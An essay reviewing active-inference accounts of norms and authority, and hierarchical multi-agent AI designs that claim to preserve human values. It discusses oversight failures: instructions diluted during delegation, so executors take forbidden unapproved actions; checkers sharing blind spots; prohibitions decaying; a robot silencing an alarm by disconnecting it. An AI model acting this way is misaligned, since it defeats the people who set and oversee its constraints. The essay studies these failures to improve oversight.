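The warehouse robot that preferred the dock at only 0.6 went to look at the corridor instead. Suppose the managers put up a sign with an arrow to the dock. The robot has learned that it sees this sign with probability 0.8 when the dock is the expected destination and 0.2 when the shelf is. The shelf's score was better by 0.29 nats, but the sign adds ln 4, or 1.39 nats, in favour of the dock, so the robot goes there. If it chose at random with the probabilities given by the formula, its chance of going to the dock would rise from 43% to 75%.

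The managers' sign works like a habit, E, that applies only while the sign is in view. The robot's preferences, C, and its beliefs about the corridor stay the same. The sign saves the agent a lot of computation, just as a red light on an empty road at 4 am spares a driver from having to work out what other people would expect.

According to *Representation Wars*, a paper on the same idea, deontic value can supplement or even replace the agent's usual inference from observations to hidden states. This makes a cue quick to act on but easy to abuse. An agent that stops at a stop sign without considering the traffic will also stop at a sign that somebody forged or forgot to take down.

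People create deontic cues partly by acting on them, as when walkers wear a path across a park. Constant and colleagues represent this with counts, similar to the counts some agents use to learn their own preferences. A norm that many people have followed is therefore hard for a few to change and easy for newcomers to learn. Constant and colleagues add that a traffic light would have little influence if anyone who wanted to cross could turn it green.

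### What others expect

An institution can set norms without instructing each person separately. *Thinking through other minds* (Veissière, Constant and colleagues, 2019) argues that people learn norms by taking part in shared practices and inferring what others expect, both about the world and about how to behave. On this view, other people's expectations are the main regularities humans use to predict and organise behaviour.

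Some of these expectations form a script, which is shared knowledge of how a type of situation normally goes. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* (Albarracin, Constant and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes strong scripts, which specify a sequence of actions, from weak ones, which describe only what an agent might encounter. A strong restaurant script might have the customer sit down, order, eat and pay. Psychologists tend to locate scripts in people's minds, and sociologists in the practices that make up an institution. The paper uses active inference to cover both.

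A script can give different roles to different agents, which a single preference can't do. If every robot in a warehouse preferred "parcel at the dock", they might all arrive at once. A script could have one robot unload while the next waits at a line, and each could then predict what the other would do.

An agent can know a script without following it. *A Variational Approach to Scripts* draws on the psychologist Robert Abelson, who gave three conditions for scripted behaviour. The person must have a stable idea of the script, the situation must call for it, and the person must "enter" it. A witness who knows how testimony works and is standing in a courtroom may still refuse to take the oath.

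### Do artificial agents follow norms?

Most of the evidence is about people. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people compared the sizes of shapes or lines, and some went along with the group's judgement. Constant and colleagues cite a later version by Deutsch and Gerard, which suggested that people conform partly to gain approval and partly because they treat other people's judgements as evidence. In another study, people were more likely to side with the majority when it was large enough and they were unsure of themselves.

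These results fit the theory but don't test it. People who only learned from other people's answers would behave much the same way without any deontic cues. Constant and colleagues call their model "purely theoretical" and say that experiments and simulations are needed to establish whether deontic cues explain results like Asch's.

A designer can easily make an artificial agent follow a norm by building the norm into its decision rule, as in the example of the warehouse sign. It is harder to show that agents can learn which cues carry a norm and keep to it even when they would gain by breaking it. *Transcendental model selection* (Rahman and Pashea, 2026) describes a simulation intended to study part of this problem, in which agents gather scarce resources and signal to each other. The first version of the agents can learn about particular individuals, the second can also sort strangers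 into an in-group and an out-group, and the third has to develop its own categories. The simulation is still in development, so it doesn't yet provide evidence that artificial agents follow norms.

Rahman and Pashea's theory also includes a precision parameter, α, which sets how strongly cultural norms constrain an agent's more personal motives. Suppose a witness's own interests favour lying by 4 to 1, while the norm favours honesty by 9 to 1. In a simplified version of the theory, the norm's odds are raised to the power α. The witness then tells the truth 43% of the time if α is 0.5, 69% if it is 1 and 95% if it is 2.

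Raising α makes an agent more obedient to the norm whether or not the norm is good. Rahman and Pashea acknowledge that their framework ensures only that a group's values are shared, and that a demagogue could establish harmful ones. They want α to vary, so that agents can rely on their culture but also recognise when its norms need revision. They don't think computation alone can identify which norms are good.

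### When authorities disagree

An agent may also be subject to several authorities that want different things. Suppose a national agency and a city council both set preferences over a delivery robot's three routes. The agency strongly prefers the northern route and the council the southern one. Each gives the central route a probability of 0.29 and the other authority's favourite 0.01.

| | North | Central | South |
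|---|---|---|---|
| National agency | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| City council | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Multiply and rescale | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Average | 0.355 | 0.29 | 0.355 |
| Agency takes precedence | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the preferences gives the central route a probability of about 0.86, although neither authority ranks it first. This happens because multiplication nearly gives each authority a veto. Averaging makes the central route the least likely of the three. If the agency takes precedence, the council's preference has no effect.

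Each rule can be reasonable. Multiplication suits cases where both authorities must find the result acceptable, though the compromise can be bad for other reasons, as when a car and its driver disagree about which side of an obstacle to pass. Averaging suits a robot that makes many trips and chooses its route at random, because each authority gets its preferred route about a third of the time. Precedence makes sense if the law already settles which authority is superior, a question the Spatial Web draft leaves open.

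The rules also differ in how much an authority can gain by exaggerating. If the agency doubles the precision of its preference, averaging gives the northern route 0.43 and the southern one 0.35, so a robot that always takes the preferred route goes north. Multiplication still gives the central route 0.83, and the agency would have to quadruple its precision to put the northern route ahead. An authority that can set its own precision therefore has a reason to claim more precision than it needs.

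In their white paper, Friston and colleagues build a generative model by multiplying factors together, so an engineer might combine preferences the same way without thinking of it as a decision about authority. But in this example, the choice of rule for combining preferences determines which route the robot takes, even though neither authority's preferences have changed, so the choice is political and needs a political justification.

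### A theory of agents composed of agents

Institutions and their members change each other's goals, but a simple combination rule treats the authorities' preferences as fixed. Kulveit argues that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical theory of "hierarchical agency", in which agents are composed of other agents. For example, a company may want its employees to be more loyal, while the employees influence what the company pursues. Kulveit counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it is useful for predicting its behaviour, and he is interested in systems where this works for both the group and its members.

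Kulveit compares the present situation to the time before game theory, when people had written about cooperation and conflict in war, gambling and board games but had no common mathematics for them. Game theory provided it, and he hopes for a similar breakthrough for hierarchies. Game theory isn't enough for hierarchies because it normally takes the players and their goals as given. It can help predict how employees will respond to a bonus, but it usually leaves out how working for a company changes what they want.

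Mechanism design, a branch of economics, looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce a desired result. Kulveit discussed it in a dialogue with the language model Claude, which objected that the theory represents the members as agents but the institution as a mechanism, a different type of mathematical object. This is a problem if the institution is also a member of something larger, as a company is of an industry. Public choice theory, which applies economics to politics, may have the same weakness.

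Active inference appeals to Kulveit because it describes everything in terms of beliefs, and because prediction and control can run in both directions between levels. But he told Filan that its mathematics isn't fully developed, and compared it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s. He also wants a theory that can express whether a group is kind to its members and whether their values change fairly. The divergence between intended and actual outcomes can't express either, because it is zero whether a superordinate persuades its subordinates to want what it wants or replaces everyone who disagrees.

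Kulveit thinks such a theory would help with AI systems that learn several goals, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and with aligning an AI with a person whose goals conflict. He argues more convincingly that the theory is missing than that it would resemble game theory, since nobody yet knows whether companies, minds and states have enough in common for one set of equations to be useful.

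### Authority and power

Friston and colleagues briefly discuss power in the ethics section of their white paper. They suggest that a network of agents could have additional layers to monitor the whole and help organise what the network pays attention to. They acknowledge that this raises "the question of authority and power". Designers, they write, must consider how varied and vulnerable individual perspectives are, and must understand and counterbalance possible abuses of power.

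They also warn that introducing AI into societies with existing hierarchies can do harm. Biased data will produce biased systems whatever technology the designers use. Explicit models may make bias easier to find, because people can query and examine them, but the authors don't think technical measures are enough. They expect some combination of new social policies, government regulation and ethical norms to be necessary.

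This is a sensible position, but it doesn't say who would regulate the network or what powers they would have. The paper then offers the human body as an encouraging example of nested intelligences that work together. The comparison is weak on this issue, because a body routinely discards and replaces its cells. The paper itself rejects ant colonies as a model for people because most ants are replaceable.

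*The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* suggests ways to detect power. One is to see which of two agents changes its beliefs more when they come to agree. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that a chemical is dangerous and a company is 20% sure. After talks, the regulator is 88% sure and the company 85%. The divergence between old and new beliefs is about 0.002 nats for the regulator and 0.98 for the company, so the company's beliefs changed much more. This could mean that the regulator has more power or that it had better evidence.

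Another measure is "empowerment", the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens next. If a manager can give one of two orders and the staff always obey, the manager has one bit of empowerment. If the staff carry out the other order one time in ten, whichever order they receive, this falls to 0.53 bits. Albarracin and colleagues suggest measuring the empowerment of an organisation's members as well as its leader, to find out how much bargaining power they have. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't apply either measure to a real organisation.

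### Changing the rules and refusing them

In the same work on power, Albarracin and colleagues argue that hierarchies are inevitable but should be transparent, adaptable and open to challenge. They want scripts to be "read-writable" by the people who depend on them. This is compatible with the point that traffic lights work because drivers can't change them at will, as long as changing a rule takes a separate, slower process. For example, a driver can ask the council to remove a light.

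If a rule changes too often, people can't learn what to expect, but a rule that hardly ever changes may outlast the reasons for it. A revision also takes effect slowly, because people need time to learn what to expect under the new rule. Suppose a company tells everyone to keep left in a corridor where 900 of 1,000 observed people kept right. Someone who learns only by counting would have to see another 800 people keep left before expecting both sides equally. Engineers could reset the robots' counts overnight, but not the staff's, so for a while the robots and the people might walk into each other.

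Whether a subordinate can refuse a rule depends partly on how its designers represent the cue for that rule. Suppose a robot is at a red light and has to cross to reach an injured person. It has learned that it sees a red light with probability 0.99 when the expected plan is to stop and 0.01 when the expected plan is to cross. The light favours stopping by 4.6 nats. If the robot gives the person's survival a preferred probability of 0.999, and is certain that the person will live if it crosses and die if it stops, its preference favours crossing by 6.9 nats, so it crosses.

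If the designers had used zero instead of 0.01, no preference could have made the robot cross. But leaving it at 0.01 also lets the robot break the rule for any other sufficiently strong preference, including a mistaken one. A legislature can instead write exceptions into the law, as many do for ambulances. The legislature then keeps the decision, but it has to anticipate the emergencies.

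## Designs that claim to keep human preferences intact

People and their institutions may be several levels above the agent that finally acts. Bo Wen, a researcher at IBM, argues in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* that a hierarchy of language-model agents could pass human values down to its lowest level. Toby St Clere Smithe, who worked at the VERSES lab that produced the ecosystems white paper, has a more mathematical design for agents that manage other agents.

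Neither reports an experiment. The best measurements come from teams of language-model agents, most of which are not active-inference agents because they have no explicit C and don't rank their plans by expected free energy. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models fit the theory except that they lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. The measurements can therefore show what happens to written instructions, but they don't test active inference.

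### A hierarchy that runs on text

Most active-inference agents store their models as tables of numbers. Wen objects that these tables are hard to read, take expertise to design and don't scale to complicated environments. In his design, a language model writes and interprets the agent's model as text. His examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another.

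| Part | What the text might say |
|---|---|
| A | A pattern with diagonal symmetry should have matching cells on either side of the diagonal |
| B | Rotating a pattern turns it 90 degrees clockwise and keeps its structure |
| C | Find a simple solution that satisfies every test case |
| D | Most puzzles involve geometric changes that preserve the main pattern |

Higher-level agents give their subordinates C (preferences over outcomes) and D (prior beliefs about initial states). The agents sit inside nested Markov blankets, with human values at the outermost layer. Each instruction has a precision, which represents the sender's confidence. High precision makes the instruction a firm command, while low precision lets the subordinate respond to new evidence. For example, a scheduler might tell one robot "always use the dock" with high precision and another "use the dock unless you have a good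 reason not to" with low precision.

Agents report errors upwards and give the most attention to whatever has the highest variational free energy. To carry out a plan, an agent can do the work itself, assign it to a subordinate it has worked with before, or advertise it to new ones. Wen expects agents to prefer subordinates with a history of low free energy. If every candidate's free energy is high, an agent may split the work among several of them to learn more.

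The agents also have to estimate free energy in words. To check these estimates, Wen has the language model interpret two equivalent formulas and keep reasoning until the interpretations agree. This could catch careless reasoning, but a model that has misjudged a situation can make the same mistake in both interpretations.

Wen claims that this structure provides three safety guarantees: an error in a lower-level agent can't spread beyond that agent's Markov blanket without approval from above, several agents can verify a critical decision, and preferences stay consistent with human values as they pass down.

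### Keeping errors inside a boundary

A Markov blanket doesn't by itself stop errors from spreading, because it doesn't limit how much influence passes through it. In the flock that Maisto and colleagues simulated, every bird had its own blanket, but the designers made alarm spread from neighbour to neighbour. In 32 of 500 runs, the alarm had not fully died down when the second predator arrived 30 steps later.

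Containment therefore depends on the higher-level agent, which can reject an error only if it recognises it. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar arrangement. An "orchestrator" divided a list of factual questions among "executors", which could search the web and sent back only their final answers. One question asked for the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel. The orchestrator, GPT-5, mistook this for a film and asked an executor about the film. The executor found the right book three times in its searches but guessed 1913, and the orchestrator adopted the guess.

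Wen's guarantee concerns errors that begin at lower levels. The higher-level agent introduced this mistake and passed it down, so the guarantee would not cover how the mistake began.

His design also relies on subordinates to report their problems. When a website refused access in Stojanovska and colleagues' tests, an agent working alone still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% for systems that had to delegate. The lone agent could detect which page had failed and look elsewhere, while an orchestrator received information about the failure only if the executor reported it. Telling executors to report such failures brought limited gains.

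### Several checkers with the same blind spot

Adding agents to check plans helps less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three agents misses 10% of unsafe plans. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. But if half of each agent's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss about 5%, or fifty times as many. Adding more agents with the same blind spot would barely lower that rate.

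Agents that run on the same language model are likely to share some blind spots, and Wen's framework doesn't require different models. Giving the agents different preferences wouldn't solve the problem, since an agent that prefers to stop unsafe plans can still fail to recognise one.

A different kind of checker may help more. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an orchestrator turn each requirement in a user's request into a quotation and a condition that a program could test. They compared the program with a language-model checker on the same decisions, made by agents running on the small model Qwen3-8B. The program caught 78.7% of the decisions that violated a requirement, and the language model caught 59.0%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that at least one agent in a chain verify its work against an independent source.

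### Inheriting human values

The claim about values matters most for control from above, but other parts of Wen's design undermine it. An agent can get its preferences from the level above, but it can also learn them from its environment. A learned preference can drift away from the one set by the level above, as it did in the robot that learned to prefer a disconnected alarm.

A high-level agent can also create new agents with different preferences and initial beliefs when prediction errors persist. In Wen's example, the old agents believe that a puzzle's transformations never change the number of objects, and the new ones accept that objects can merge or split. This is a sensible change that only requires new beliefs. But the same mechanism could remove a preference that people wanted to keep. Suppose a robot always waits for people to leave a corridor, which makes its delivery times hard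 to predict. A replacement with a weaker preference for waiting might have smaller prediction errors. A designer could prevent this by letting the high-level agent change initial beliefs (D) but not preferences (C), but Wen doesn't include that restriction.

He does suggest starting the system with unchangeable safety constraints in the agents' prompts. This preserves a constraint's wording but doesn't ensure that agents keep following it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prohibitions lost their effect as the context grew, while requirements to do something kept theirs. Agents kept starting their messages with a required status label at nearly every opportunity, so a supervisor who checked only for the label would have missed the broken prohibitions. The decay isn't inevitable, since one model, Gemma 4 31B, had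 almost no violations in 363 trials.

Choosing subordinates with low free energy doesn't ensure obedience either, because the formula for variational free energy in Wen's paper doesn't contain C. When an agent's beliefs are exact, its free energy is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what it observed. Suppose the scheduler wants 80% of parcels at the dock and compares two robots:

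| Robot | What it does | What it predicts | Average free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Takes every parcel to the shelf | Shelf, with 99% confidence | 0.01 nats |
| Second | Takes 80% of parcels to the dock | Dock, with 80% confidence | 0.50 nats |

A scheduler that followed Wen's rule would give its work to the first robot, which never uses the dock. Wen also expects agents to build reputations from their free-energy records and use them to bargain for resources. This could encourage them to seek predictable work, whether or not it was the work people most wanted done.

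Wen acknowledges that his predictions are hypothetical. He warns that reasoning in text may take too much computation and be hard to debug, and that language may not make an agent's thinking transparent. He also warns that competition between agents could produce dangerous behaviour and that large hierarchies may coordinate poorly. He criticises Constitutional AI, which trains models on written principles, because a model may learn to sound safe without behaving safely. An agent that writes out its preferences could have the same fault. His "guarantees" are therefore better understood as design goals, and his proposal to measure how far agents drift from their original constraints would be a good way to test them.

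### A manager with a formal interface

*Structured Active Inference* (Smithe, 2024) uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Each agent has an interface, and what it can do and observe through that interface may change with its situation.

Plans can then have types, as data do in many programming languages. A robot can put down a parcel only if it is carrying one, so a plan in which an empty-handed robot puts one down is invalid, and a program can reject it before the robot moves.

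A manager agent has its own model and sits between its subordinates and the outside world. Four kinds of information pass between them:

| Direction | Information | How the receiver uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Actions that the manager's model outputs for the subordinate | To predict how its own state will change |
| Down | Observations that the manager generates | To infer its state and choose an action |
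| Up | Observations that the subordinate's model predicts | To predict how the manager's state will change |
| Up | Actions that the subordinate chooses | To infer the manager's state and choose an action for the whole group |

For example, a scheduler could generate the observation "parcel waiting for the dock", and the robot would choose a move in response. From outside, the manager and its subordinates have a single interface, so another manager can treat the group as one agent, and the same rules apply at every level.

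The list doesn't include C. In this construction, a manager steers its subordinates through what they observe, and their responses still depend on preferences they already have. Smithe separately proposes expressing goals as formal predicates, which are statements that a system's behaviour satisfies fully or to some degree. Managers could pass these down to the agents that carry them out. His paper, an extended abstract on work in progress, doesn't work through an example of a goal passed between levels this way.

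### What a proof could establish

Suppose the warehouse's managers want a robot never to enter the corridor while someone is in it. If they wrote this rule as a predicate, a program might be able to prove that, according to the robot's model, every plan the robot could choose satisfies it. Such a proof would be much stronger evidence than the robot's written promise to be careful.

However, a proof about a model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. If a robot's model puts the chance of brake failure at 1 in 10,000 per stop, a program can correctly prove that the chance of a failure in 100 stops is below 1%. If the real rate is 1 in 100, that chance is 63%. Smithe separates an agent's generative model from the process that produces its observations.

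A proof also can't establish that a predicate expresses what people want. "The alarm stays silent" is easy to check, but disconnecting the alarm also satisfies it. A proof's result can depend on which other agents are present, so a change in the group may require a new proof. Smithe's proposal includes "meta-agents" that revise their own structure to better explain their observations, and a proof about the old structure might not cover the new one.

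Chen and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence about this approach, although their agents don't use active inference. An orchestrator turns the user's request into a list of conditions. A program then digitally signs the list, so that receivers can detect any change to it, and checks the final decision against every condition. Some decisions that violated the request still got through, but none did when the researchers replaced the orchestrator's list with a correct one. The remaining errors had therefore come from how the orchestrator turned the request into conditions.

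In ordinary runs with two other models, the formal list let through more violations than a plain structured message did (11.1% against 2.8% for one model, and 16.7% against 8.3% for the other). The researchers did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

### An active-inference orchestrator

*Orchestrator* (Beckenbauer, Löwe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing Wen's kind of hierarchy. Small language models controlled two agents looking for the exit of a maze. After each step, the system scored an agent and changed its instructions, for example by telling it to explore more. In some runs, an orchestrator also reviewed both agents' progress and added recommendations to their prompts.

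The score is only loosely related to free energy. The free-energy formula requires the probability that an agent's model gives to its observations. The researchers could not get this from the language model, so they combined the entropy of the agent's messages with five equally weighted measures of inefficient movement, such as backtracking. A system that follows Wen's design may have to use a similar substitute.

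The table shows how often at least one agent escaped:

| Model and maze | Scores only | Scores and orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, medium | 26 of 36 runs (72%) | 25 of 25 (100%) |
| GPT-4.1-nano, hard | 22 of 26 (85%) | 23 of 32 (72%) |
| GPT-5-nano, medium | 20 of 25 (80%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| GPT-5-nano, hard | 23 of 36 (64%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |

Only the first row shows a clear improvement from the orchestrator. In the other three rows, the uncertainty ranges overlap. Beckenbauer and colleagues suggest that in the hard mazes the orchestrator may have given GPT-4.1-nano too much to reason about.

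These results measure the agents' success at the task and don't test whether they would obey the orchestrator. The agents and the orchestrator all had the goal of finding the exit, so no agent had to give up something it preferred. The researchers had also written the basic plan in advance, as a fixed sequence of steps.

### What happens to an instruction during delegation

Other studies test more directly whether an instruction survives. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used simulated office tasks in which an agent had to meet a condition before acting, such as getting security approval before sharing a document. A reviewer correctly identified the missing condition in every case. Another step produced a handoff for an executor, which chose what to do without seeing the full policy.

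| Type of handoff | Condition lost its force | Executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the condition in full | 0% | 0% |
| Left responsibility for it to someone else | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Weakened handoffs often still mentioned the condition, so a keyword search would miss the dilution. In one example, the handoff described the missing approval as a formality that should not delay the work. In terms of Wen's framework, the preference kept its subject but lost precision.

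The percentages don't show how often this happens in real offices, because Sun and colleagues chose types of handoff that might weaken a condition, and their basic setup had the executor proceed despite mere caveats. The experiment is better evidence about the cause. When the researchers restored the full condition to weakened handoffs, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

They also left the handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check for authorisation. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, although about 95% of the handoffs still had the fault. A superordinate that watched only the final actions would conclude that its instructions were arriving intact. Forbidden actions might rise again if the same handoff went to an agent without the extra check.

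Delegation can also change the task. When someone asked for the release year of the 2026 book *The Night We Met*, the orchestrator, GPT-5, instructed its executor to find the year of a song with the same title. The executor answered 2015, which was correct for the song. In Stojanovska and colleagues' tests on facts too recent to be in the models' training data, agents working alone were right 75% of the time on average, compared with 66% for systems that had to delegate. On older facts, both scored 77%. Orchestrators did the most damage when they filled in missing information with guesses. All four models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

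Such guesses are more likely to accumulate in a long chain. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), models of learning predict that when each learner sees only the previous one's output, the message drifts towards what the learners already expect. The cart's target similarly moved towards its subordinates' own preferences. If every agent runs on the same language model, they may all shift the message in the same direction.

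But the fraction lost can vary from step to step, unlike in the simplest dilution formulas. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) measured how documents changed over repeated interactions with a model. GPT-4o's score fell to 45.6% after two interactions but was still 14.7% after twenty. At a constant rate of loss, almost nothing would have been left. Frontier models lost about 25% over twenty interactions. Most of the models tested handled Python code without loss, so a precise format may help.

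*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that restrictive prompts and less random word choice reduced distortion when models repeatedly processed the same text, but didn't eliminate it. *MasDrift* (2026) proposes that delegation may copy or narrow the authority a user has granted, but never widen it. Under this rule, an agent with permission to prepare a payment does not gain permission to send it by finishing the preparation. Chen and colleagues report that reminding agents of the original request at each call reduced unauthorised actions in the *MasDrift* study. This result supports the earlier argument for checking every level against the original preference.

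### When the original preference is wrong

All these remedies assume that the top-level preference is worth preserving. Suppose a company wants safe sites and tells the maintenance robots at 100 sites to keep the alarms silent. If the instruction reaches every robot unchanged and each one disconnects its alarm, as in the earlier example, the company loses all 100 alarms at once.

The checks described above could all pass. The signature on the instruction would be valid, every robot's preference would match the original, and the divergence between the intended and actual readings could be close to zero. Extra agents that checked the robots' work against the same instruction would not object. As Chen and colleagues point out, a signature can protect a list of requirements that was already incomplete.

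Imperfect transfer would make a uniform failure less likely. If each robot had an independent 10% chance of misunderstanding the instruction, about ten sites would behave differently on average, and the contrast might alert the company to its mistake. But random misunderstanding is a poor safety measure, because robots would misunderstand good instructions just as often. Giving some agents an independent way to measure safety and the authority to question the instruction would be better.

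The company could also send out a correction, but language-model agents often handle revised goals badly. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) found that agents performed worse when users replaced or withdrew parts of a request, and that the length of the conversation explained only some of the decline. In tasks that involved calling software functions, agents often put the new value in the wrong place. Even a robot that understood the correction might leave its alarm disconnected unless the new instruction told it to repair the damage. The company would do better to try a new preference at one site first, and to inspect both the site and the robot's reports before sending the preference to the other 99.
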